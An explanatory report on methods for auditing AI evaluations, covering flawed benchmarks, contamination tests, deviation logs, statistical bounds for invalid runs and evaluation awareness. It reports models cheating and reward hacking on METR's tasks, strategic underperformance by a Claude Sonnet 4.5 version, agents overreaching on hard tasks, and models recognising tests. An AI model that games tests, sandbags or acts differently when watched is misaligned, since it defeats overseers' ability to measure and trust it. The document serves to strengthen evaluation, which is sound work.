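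FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar share of errors even though expert mathematicians had vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged errors, Epoch AI released a revised version on 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

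Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, so its 42% is a share of the full benchmark, while the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of only part of that benchmark. Across the full benchmarks, the audits found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro and 42% of FrontierMath. These figures are only roughly comparable because the audits defined faults differently and Epoch AI may have corrected errors that weren't fatal.

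All three audits came from organisations with an interest in the results. OpenAI's models compete on the two coding benchmarks, and a test that rejects correct answers makes those models look worse. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses. The findings are still credible, partly because OpenAI reported contamination in its own models and retracted its recommendation within months.

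### Comparing the grader with people

People who mark a sample of answers to check an automated grader should do so without seeing its marks. Their overall agreement with the grader is a poor measure of how well it did. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to build an exploit, a grader that marks every attempt as a failure will agree with people 98% of the time and miss every success. The evaluator should therefore report wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately. Drawing part of the sample from the passes and part from the failures also helps, because a random sample might include almost no successes.

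This check misses errors that people and the grader share. If both use the same wrong answer key, they will agree on the wrong score.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another and with automated ones. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' findings about what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' findings in 74% of cases. The biggest gap was over lax tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI had the engineers judge each task before seeing the agents' analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with it. OpenAI considers the agents' labels conservative, and using the agents alone would have found 49 fewer broken tasks.

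### Testing for contamination

A model is contaminated if its training data included the test's questions or answers. One warning sign is success on a task that should be nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

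OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the official solution, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to see what they could recall. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the solution in its questions. All three models reproduced the official solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the problem's ID number.

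A model that can recite an answer has almost certainly seen it. The evaluator learns much less when the model can't, because training on a problem may make it easier to solve even if no prompt gets the model to repeat it. The test also doesn't measure how much contamination raised the score. Measuring that requires new questions of similar difficulty that no model has seen, which are expensive to write. Gray Swan and Epoch AI both keep most or all of their questions private for this reason.

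Models can also find answers during the test. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the internet, one such case for o3, and none for the other models. Searching the training data would not have revealed these cases, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts or cut off internet access. Cutting it off may make the test less realistic if real users would have access.

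### Confirming the model and its settings

The last check is to compare what ran with what the evaluator meant to run. Epoch AI makes this easier for others by publishing its settings for FrontierMath. A model gets up to 1,000,000 tokens, has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000, and can run Python with a listed set of libraries for up to 30 seconds at a time. Anyone who gets a different score can check whether they used the same limits.

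A model can change while keeping the same name. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Someone who compared the new model with an older model's launch scores might mistake the effect of an update to the older model for a difference between the two models.

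The check depends on records that the developer or the hosting company supplies. If a company changes a model without changing its version label, the logs will still look correct. An evaluator can repeat a few questions at the start and end of testing and compare the answers, but a small change would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

### Keeping a deviation log

Evaluators should enter every irregularity in a deviation log so that someone else can check how they handled it. Each entry needs to cover:

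- what happened;
- when someone found it, and who;
- which runs it affected;
- whether it probably made the score too high or too low;
- what the evaluator did about it;
- whether the person who made that decision had already seen the scores.

Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath is a good start. It gives the date and the number of problems corrected and removed, and it links to the old version. It doesn't record the likely direction of the errors, or whether the people who chose which problems to remove knew how particular models had done on them.

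Clinical researchers have kept such records for longer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines, defines a protocol deviation as any departure from the design or procedures in a trial's protocol. A deviation is "important" if it may significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or the rights, safety or well-being of a participant. One example is enrolling patients who don't meet a key entry requirement. Under ICH's 2025 guideline on good clinical practice, a trial's sponsor should set the criteria for what counts as important in that trial.

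The same division would work for AI evaluations. Staff would log every problem, including trivial ones that might add up, and readers could concentrate on the important ones. An important deviation may still turn out to be too small to change the verdict, in which case it isn't material.

AI evaluators would have to widen the category, though, so that the log includes defects in the test as well as departures from the plan. Someone who ran the faulty pylint problem exactly as planned would not have deviated from any protocol, yet the result would still be wrong. The safety part of the definition is also relevant, since some cyber evaluations in 2026 were misconfigured and ran beyond their intended boundaries, which matters even if every score is correct.

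Whether the decision-maker had seen the scores also matters in medicine. ICH's guideline on trial statistics describes a "blind review", in which the team examines the data after the last patient has finished but before anyone reveals who received which treatment. The team can then decide how to handle deviations without knowing which choice would make the drug look better. An AI evaluator who already knows that dropping 12 runs would turn a fail into a pass can't be as impartial. The treatment of a few runs can change a result enormously, as METR's range of figures for GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

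Full blinding is often impossible in an AI evaluation. METR found cheating on RE-Bench by looking at high scores, and a transcript usually reveals whether the attempt succeeded. Instead, one person can find the irregularity and another can decide what to do about it, following written rules and without seeing the overall result. A small team may not have a second person available, and if so, the team should note this in the log.

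The entry below comes from an invented evaluation of the claim "this model cannot build a working exploit without human help". The model would pass if it failed all 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The server that the model was supposed to attack did not start, so the model could not have succeeded |
| When and by whom found | 9 November 2026, by a reviewer reading a random sample of transcripts |
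| Runs affected | 14 attempts at task 31 and 3 at task 12; the reviewer searched the logs of all 1,000 runs for the same error |
| Likely direction | Score too low, which favours a pass on this rule-out claim |
| Correction | An engineer fixed the start-up script and repeated the 17 attempts with the same model version and token budget; the original runs remain in the log, marked invalid |
| Had the decision-maker seen the scores? | Yes; the lead evaluator knew that no attempt had succeeded so far |

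The "yes" in the last row would be more worrying if the lead evaluator had excluded the 17 runs instead of repeating them, because excluding them would have preserved the pass. Repeating them could only put the pass at risk, since a single success would have refuted the claim. A reader can work this out only because the log records the direction of the error, the correction and what the lead evaluator knew at the time.

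## Calculating whether the flaws could change the result

A deviation log may have dozens of entries, and most won't affect the verdict. To find the ones that could, the evaluator recalculates the result under each reasonable way of handling a flaw and checks whether the system still passes.

### When a flaw is material

A flaw is material if some plausible treatment of it changes whether the system passes. The evaluator can usually count the affected runs as failures, count them as successes, exclude them or repeat them. A treatment is plausible if a competent evaluator could have defended it before anyone saw the scores.

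A large flaw may not change the result if the system passed by a wide margin. Suppose a customer-service system has to answer 70% of 1,000 billing questions correctly and gets 900 right. The evaluator then learns that 100 of those 900 questions were in the system's training data. Even if the evaluator marks all 100 as wrong, the system scores 80% and passes.

The invented exploit test in the deviation log had no margin, so the 17 runs in which the target server didn't start could have changed the result, even though they were only 1.7% of the test.

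A flaw can also be material to one claim but not another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's time horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times used to estimate them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An 11-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 25 hours, so the error could change the result if the criterion is 16 hours.

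The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. These results come from one forum author, ErnestScribbler, and AI wrote most of the code. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

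### Which way the error points

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts to build an exploit and the grader accepts 24 of them, or 12%. The claim is that the model succeeds less than 20% of the time. If the grader rejects a share *f* of the exploits that work, and never accepts one that doesn't, the true number of successes is 24 / (1 − *f*). At *f* = 40%, the model succeeded 40 times, or 20%, so the claim is false.

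The same fault, rejecting correct answers, does not undermine a pass when a system has to reach a minimum score. If a coding system has to fix 80% of the bugs it receives and the grader accepts its fixes for 85% of them, counting any correct fixes that the grader rejected would only raise the score. A fail would be unreliable, because the system might have reached 80% with a more accurate grader.

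| Effect of the flaw | Rule-out pass | Rule-out fail | Attainment pass | Attainment fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | Unsafe | Stands | Stands | Unsafe |
| Score too high | Stands | Unsafe | Unsafe | Stands |

An evaluator who is short of time can start with the flaws that could change the verdict. The others still belong in the log, since someone may later use the same score to support a different claim. For example, a security company that wants a model to find exploits would read the 12% as an attainment result.

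One measurement can contain errors in both directions. METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional would know about their own work, which would make horizons too high. But METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which suggests that METR's horizons are too low. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that they do.

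### Bounds for invalid runs

The evaluator can calculate the largest possible error from invalid runs without knowing why they went wrong. Let *n* be the total number of runs, *s* the number of valid successes, *m* the number of invalid runs, and *x* the unknown number of invalid runs that would have succeeded if the test had worked properly. Since *x* is between 0 and *m*, the success rate (*s* + *x*)/*n* is between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *m*)/*n*.

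These bounds differ by *m*/*n*, the share of invalid runs. To pass, the model's upper bound must be below the ceiling for a rule-out claim, and its lower bound must reach the required level for an attainment claim.

Chance also affects the score, so a model with a true success rate of 21% will sometimes score 17% in 200 runs. Evaluators can allow for this with a one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate were at that limit, a score as low as the observed one would occur only about 5% of the time. The limits below use the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions.

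Consider an invented rule-out test with 200 runs, 24 valid successes and a ceiling of 20%. The evaluator decided in advance that the model passes if the upper limit on its success rate is below 20% and fails if the observed rate is above 20%. Any other result supports neither verdict. If no runs were invalid, the observed rate would be 12% and the upper limit about 16%, so the model would pass.

| Invalid runs | Lower bound | Upper bound | 95% upper limit at the upper bound | Worst-case result |
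|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 14% | about 18.5% | Pass |
| 10 | 12% | 17% | about 22% | Neither |
| 20 | 12% | 22% | about 27% | Fail |

With 4 invalid runs, the model passes even if all 4 would have succeeded. With 10, the worst-case success rate is still below the ceiling, but 200 runs are too few to show that the true rate is also below it. With 20, the model can pass or fail depending on how the evaluator counts them. The model can have at most 6 invalid runs and still pass in the worst case, because a seventh would raise the upper confidence limit to 20.2%, which is above the ceiling.

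A larger test would solve the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. If the evaluator made 1,000 runs with the same proportions as in the 10-run case, the worst-case rate would still be 17%, but the limit would fall to about 19%, so the system would pass. If 10% of the runs are invalid, as in the last row, the worst case stays at 22% however many runs the evaluator adds.

Six runs in 200 is a small allowance. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Claude Fable 5.2 one of the lower published cheating rates, 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, and even that would mean about 8 invalid runs in 200. Gray Swan measured 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At that rate, the bounds would be almost 63 percentage points apart and could hardly support any verdict.

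The upper limits in the table also assume that the runs are independent, which is often wrong when a model attempts the same task several times. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 200 runs were 5 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and the model either always or never solved each task, the evaluator would have only 40 independent results. The limit for a 14% rate would then be about 25%, and the model would no longer pass with 4 invalid runs.

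The bounds account only for the invalid runs that the evaluator found, so runs with undetected cheating still count among the 24 successes. For a rule-out claim, this makes the count too high, so a pass still holds. For an attainment claim, it makes the lower bound too high, so the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of the number of cheating runs that reviewers missed.

The method also doesn't help when a flaw affects every run, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, because *m* would equal *n* and the bounds would run from 0 to 100%.

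### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A success rate weights every run equally, but many evaluations use metrics that don't. METR's time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so a small number of invalid runs on those tasks can change it much more than they would change a success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The curve can be written as:

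*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. These are human hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

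In June 2026, METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in three ways. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
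| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none published |

When the runs are excluded, the top of the interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high because long tasks were left without data.

METR had little data on long tasks to begin with. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR normally makes six runs at each task, so it would have about 30 runs on tasks of that length. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* had complained that another range of task lengths in the suite contained only 14 samples, so one or two extra successes there would raise the horizon significantly.

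The curve can show where the model's ability runs out only if the model fails some long tasks. When METR counts cheating runs as failures, the curve drops for long tasks. When METR excludes those runs, many of the failures on long tasks disappear, and the remaining data fit a horizon of 13 hours almost as well as one of several years.

The cheating was probably concentrated in certain tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in half its runs at random, it would have cheated in all six attempts on only about one task in 64. Several long tasks lost every run to cheating, which suggests that it cheated in far more than half its attempts at those tasks. This fits METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them.

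Whether the cheating was material depends on the claim. The standard rule would support a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has a shorter horizon than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more, but the other two estimates would contradict it, so the cheating would be material. Every rule would support a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of at least 5 hours, because even the lowest interval starts at 5 hours.

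GPT-5.4's estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers found the reward hacking. If the ceiling had been 10 hours, that correction would have changed the verdict.

METR had to judge a different claim, because OpenAI doesn't define its Critical level for AI self-improvement in hours. METR used its other evidence, the benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

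The trend gives some reason to doubt the highest estimate. METR had added Mythos Preview to its chart only seven weeks earlier. Going from 16 hours to 270 takes about four doublings, or 16 months of progress if horizons double every four months. However, the 16 hours was a minimum, and past progress can't rule out a sudden jump, which testing a new model is partly meant to detect. The other benchmark scores are stronger evidence in principle, but METR didn't publish them in its summary, so readers can't check whether cheating affected them too.

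The hours need some caution because METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line, but a figure such as 270 hours lies far beyond most of the tasks and depends on the curve continuing in the same way.

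### How clinical trials handle the same choice

Drug researchers face a version of METR's problem when patients don't follow the treatment plan. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they count all patients in their originally assigned groups, including those who stopped taking the drug. In a per-protocol analysis, they count only the patients who followed the plan.

Suppose researchers assign 100 patients to a drug. Sixty take it as instructed, and 30 of them recover. The other 40 stop because of side effects, and 4 of them recover. The recovery rate is 50% per protocol (30 of 60) and 34% by intention to treat (34 of 100). The per-protocol figure makes the drug look more effective because it leaves out the people who couldn't tolerate it.

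Excluding cheating runs has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs are disproportionately on easy tasks, and the score is too high. When METR excluded the cheating runs, its estimate rose from 11.3 to 71 hours.

Counting cheating as failure is closer to intention to treat, because every run stays in the total. The match is imperfect because researchers can still measure the outcome of a patient who stops taking a drug, whereas nobody knows whether a model that stole the answer could have solved the task honestly. The evaluator has to assign a result to that run, and counting it as a success would also keep every run in the total.

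In medicine too, whether intention to treat is the cautious choice depends on what researchers want to show. Patients who stop treatment make the two groups look more alike. That makes it harder to show that a drug is better than the alternative, so ICH's guideline on trial statistics favours an analysis close to intention to treat for that purpose. The same effect makes it easier to show that a drug is no worse than the alternative, and the guideline warns that the analysis is generally not conservative in that case.

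The cautious way to count cheating similarly depends on the claim. But intention to treat protects a comparison between randomly formed groups. Most AI evaluations test a single model with no comparison group, so AI evaluators can't expect all the same benefits.

### Combining several flaws

Two flaws that wouldn't change the result separately can change it together. In the test with 200 runs and 24 valid successes, suppose the model cheated in 4 runs, and in 4 others the grader may have rejected a working exploit. Either flaw alone gives a worst case of 28 successes, or 14%, with an upper limit of about 18.5%. Together they give 32 successes, or 16%, and the upper limit rises to about 20.7%, so the model no longer passes.

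The evaluator should calculate the worst case for all the flaws combined before dismissing any one of them as too small to matter. A run with two flaws counts only once. After adding up the runs, the evaluator should account for sampling error.

It also helps to separate corrected errors from unresolved ones. If reviewers confirm that 3 of the 24 accepted exploits don't work, the evaluator subtracts them, and *s* becomes 21. If reviewers only suspect that some don't work, a cautious evaluator still counts all 24 when testing a rule-out claim. The evaluator shouldn't use a suspected error in one direction to offset a suspected error in the other.

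Adding up runs doesn't work when a flaw changes the scale of the measurement. Taken at face value, the 2.3-fold error in human times means that each of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Combined with the cheating, this error would widen the range from 11.3–270 hours to about 5–620 hours. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that both problems are at their worst at once.

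Evaluators can often get a narrower range by simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, recalculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. This works best for random errors, which partly cancel out across many tasks. When ErnestScribbler allowed for ordinary uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and neither does the choice of how to count cheating. The evaluator should run a separate simulation for each of the three ways of counting it, because an average of the three would look precise but wouldn't correspond to any actual rule.

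### When the bounds are too wide

Bounds are too wide to use when they include both passing and failing results and the evaluator has no good reason to prefer one part of the range. Ordinary sampling error can cause the same problem. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although its author considers Sonnet obviously more capable.

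The best remedy is to fix the fault and repeat the invalid runs. In the example with 10 invalid runs, suppose the evaluator closes the loophole that the model exploited and repeats all 10, and the model succeeds in one. The model then has 25 successes in 200 valid runs, or 12.5%, with an upper limit of about 17%. It passes, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the original runs would have turned out. The evaluator still has to read the new transcripts in case the model found another loophole.

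Evaluators can also try to prevent the cheating. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. On CheatBench, Grok has a 78% chance of cheating and Gemini and DeepSeek 75% each, so even a partial improvement would prevent cheating in many runs. But a model may cheat more in use if its users don't give it the same instruction, so evaluators should limit any claim about its conduct to the prompt they tested.

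Sometimes the test itself needs replacing. METR's next major update on capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. This result doesn't depend on a time horizon, and it lends some support to METR's judgment in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

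### When narrower assumptions are justified

If the evaluator can't repeat the runs, a less extreme assumption than the worst case may still be reasonable. The evaluator can start by calculating how many of the invalid runs would have to have succeeded to change the verdict. With 10 invalid runs in the 200-run test, the model loses its pass only if at least 7 of them would have succeeded. That is a success rate of 70%, compared with 12.6% in the valid runs.

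Whether a 70% success rate in the invalid runs is believable depends on why they were invalid. If a power cut stopped them at random, they should resemble the other runs, and the chance of 7 or more successes in 10 runs at a rate of 12.6% is less than 1 in 20,000. An evaluator could then reasonably declare a pass, as long as the power cut had nothing to do with the model or the task. If there were 20 invalid runs instead of 10, 7 successes would still be enough to reverse the pass, and the chance of getting at least that many would rise to about 1%.

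The cause of the exclusions has to be unrelated to how well the model would have done. The server failures in the deviation log's example may not meet this condition, even though they happened before the model could do anything, because 14 of the 17 occurred during attempts at a single task. If that task was one of the easiest, the excluded runs would have been more likely than average to succeed.

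Cheating is harder to treat as random, because the model's own behaviour caused it. A model might cheat because it can't solve the task, so an honest attempt would probably have failed. It might also cheat on a task it could have solved, because cheating is quicker. METR's finding that agents overreach on hard tasks makes the first explanation more likely in general, but it doesn't establish how many of the cheated tasks in a particular evaluation the model would have solved honestly.

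Transcripts can provide more specific evidence. If the model had built most of a working exploit before it looked up the answer, the evaluator should count that run as a possible success. If it used nearly all its budget without succeeding and then cheated, counting the run as a failure is easier to defend. Someone who doesn't know the overall score should make these judgments. The evaluator should publish the worst case beside the narrower estimate so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on these judgments.

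### Fixing the rule for invalid runs beforehand

Evaluators need to decide how to score invalid runs before they see the results, because the choice of rule can determine the verdict. In the test with 20 invalid runs, counting them as failures gives a success rate of 12%. Excluding them gives 24 successes in 180 runs, or 13.3%, with an upper limit of about 18%. The model passes under both rules, but it fails if the invalid runs are counted as successes, which gives 22%. An evaluator who wanted the model to pass could choose either of the first two rules and give a respectable reason.

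METR had a standard rule before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also published the results under alternative rules, which made it obvious how much the result depended on the rule. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour result, it would have followed its own method correctly but given readers a misleading impression of how much it knew.

A written rule should cover:

- what makes a run invalid, with examples of borderline cases;
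- who decides, and whether that person can see the scores;
- how to score invalid runs for the claim in question;
- when to repeat a run, and how many times;
- what share of invalid runs is too high for a verdict.

Repeats need a limit because an evaluator who can keep rerunning a task may stop once they get the result they want. The simplest rule is to repeat each invalid run once after fixing the fault and keep the new result, whatever it is. If the repeat is also invalid, the evaluator goes back to the bounds.

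A rule that lists only known problems will eventually miss something important, because nobody can anticipate every irregularity and models keep finding new ways to cheat. The evaluator can add a default that treats any unlisted problem in the way least favourable to a pass. For a rule-out claim, that means counting the affected run as a success.

This default penalises developers even for faults they didn't cause, such as a crashed server, because the relying party needs to know whether the dangerous capability is absent, and a crash leaves that unknown no matter who caused it. The evaluator can usually remove the penalty by repeating the run.

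A harder problem is that the default gives developers a reason to reduce the cheating that evaluators can see. They could do this by training a model to follow the rules, which would be an improvement, but they could also train it to cheat less visibly, which would be worse than doing nothing. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more concerned about future models if they showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A sudden fall in the number of invalid runs would narrow the bounds, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether the model had stopped cheating or become better at hiding it.

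## When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It is harder to handle than cheating or a crashed server, because the evaluator usually can't identify the affected runs. The transcript often shows when a model has stolen an answer, so the evaluator can repeat that run, but if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its transcript may look exactly like a safe model's. Evaluation awareness can be what auditors call a pervasive flaw, which affects the evidence as a whole and can't be confined to identified parts.

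### Why counting runs doesn't help

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so dropping every run in which it mentions one may still leave affected runs. The bounds for invalid runs are then too wide to help.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would sabotage its users' work in 1% of real tasks, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the test runs, the chance that it commits no sabotage in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − 0.01(1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰⁰. The last column below shows the probability that the evaluator should give to the model being of this kind after 1,000 clean runs, assuming a prior probability of 10% and that a safe model always gives a clean result.

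| Share of runs recognised | Chance of 1,000 clean runs from the unsafe model | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If *r*, the share of runs that the model recognises as tests, is 90%, more runs still help, and 10,000 clean runs are about as convincing as 1,000 from a model that recognises none. This holds only if recognition varies at random from run to run. If the model recognises something that all the runs share, such as their simulated office setting, *r* is 100% and extra runs add nothing. The evaluator doesn't know *r* and can't work it out from the transcripts.

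A bad result is easier to use than a good one. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strategically underperforming. It also found evidence of strong evaluation awareness, according to the list of assessments in its *A Science of Scheming*. That awareness did not invalidate the finding of underperformance. A bad result is harder to use mainly when the scenario is so artificial that the model treats it as fiction and does things it wouldn't do in real use.

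Test recognition weakens claims about a model's ability less than claims about its conduct. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, so a high score supports the claim that it can. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reliable, since the model might have underperformed on purpose, which the field calls "sandbagging".

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

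Apollo received two early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo added that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

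That last sentence stops readers from treating "no egregious misalignment" as a weak pass. The statement also shows that awareness was only part of why there was no verdict. Apollo thought that better experiments might have produced evidence, so a longer evaluation might have ended differently. The system card came out on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access.

Anthropic describes the work with Apollo as inconclusive and says it remains interested in outside testing. The passage takes up less than a page of the 200-plus-page card, and the card's list of key findings on alignment omits it. Critics objected that Anthropic had treated the missing verdict as a minor procedural matter. They argued that if a leading outside evaluator couldn't get usable evidence because the model recognised its tests, Anthropic's own behavioural tests may have the same problem.

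The critics are right about the presentation. Someone who reads only the key findings learns that Anthropic does not consider awareness an obstacle, but not that an outside evaluator did. However, Anthropic did not ignore the underlying problem. It published a statement that Apollo had co-written and endorsed, and devoted a separate part of the card to experiments on awareness. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report on the same model, still recommended that the company investigate awareness more deeply.

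Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that awareness of being tested wasn't hiding important problems in Opus 4.6. It had improved its tests, watched the model in real use during pilots, and examined the model's internals. These are also the main remedies evaluators have proposed, and each supports a different, fairly narrow claim.

### How UK AISI measured awareness

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured models' awareness of being tested more systematically than most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, called Opus 4.5 Preview in the paper.

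UK AISI built its tests on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another. The testing model writes the user's messages and simulates the output of any tools the tested model calls. UK AISI found that standard Petri often produced unrealistic tools and users, so it built a version that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

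The researchers first counted how often a model brought up the possibility of a test without any prompting.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include offhand and hypothetical remarks, and the models often continued as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI had no access to its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested.

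How mentions of testing are counted also affects the result. When a tested model objected or mentioned a test, the model running the test could return to an earlier point and try again. Counting only the final attempt would have missed some mentions, so the researchers reported separate figures for the final attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

UK AISI then asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, with its own Claude Code sessions as the real examples. On ordinary coding tasks the models did about as well as chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. UK AISI had therefore largely fixed the environment, but the models could still recognize the test from the sabotage tasks themselves.

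Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion doesn't invalidate a test if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because the test still represents that use. The argument works best for tasks that models already do. For the rare, high-stakes tasks that worry safety researchers most, there is hardly any real use to compare with.

The study found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of those and judged every run in the sample a false alarm. The researchers call this "initial evidence against" a tendency in Opus 4.5 Preview that would contribute to sabotage of safety research. They add that they might have missed such a tendency, that they tested a limited set of scenarios, and that the model's awareness of being tested complicates the results. A reader can act on that wording because it gives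 the direction of the evidence without implying that the tendency has been ruled out.

UK AISI then tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Its results, published in Anthropic's system card, show why mentions of testing are a poor measure of whether a model knows it is being tested.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
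| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Awareness fell by about four fifths between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the first row's measure but rose on the other two. The second row is the most reliable measure of the ability to recognize tests, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100% on the third row but only 50% on the second. Apollo had found that Opus 4.6 often said it was being tested, so the rate of mentions also seems to depend heavily on whose tests the model takes.

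UK AISI's later study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers 297 scenarios and newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It reports no spontaneous sabotage, but every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI writes that it "can't rule out" that awareness of being tested changed the models' behaviour.

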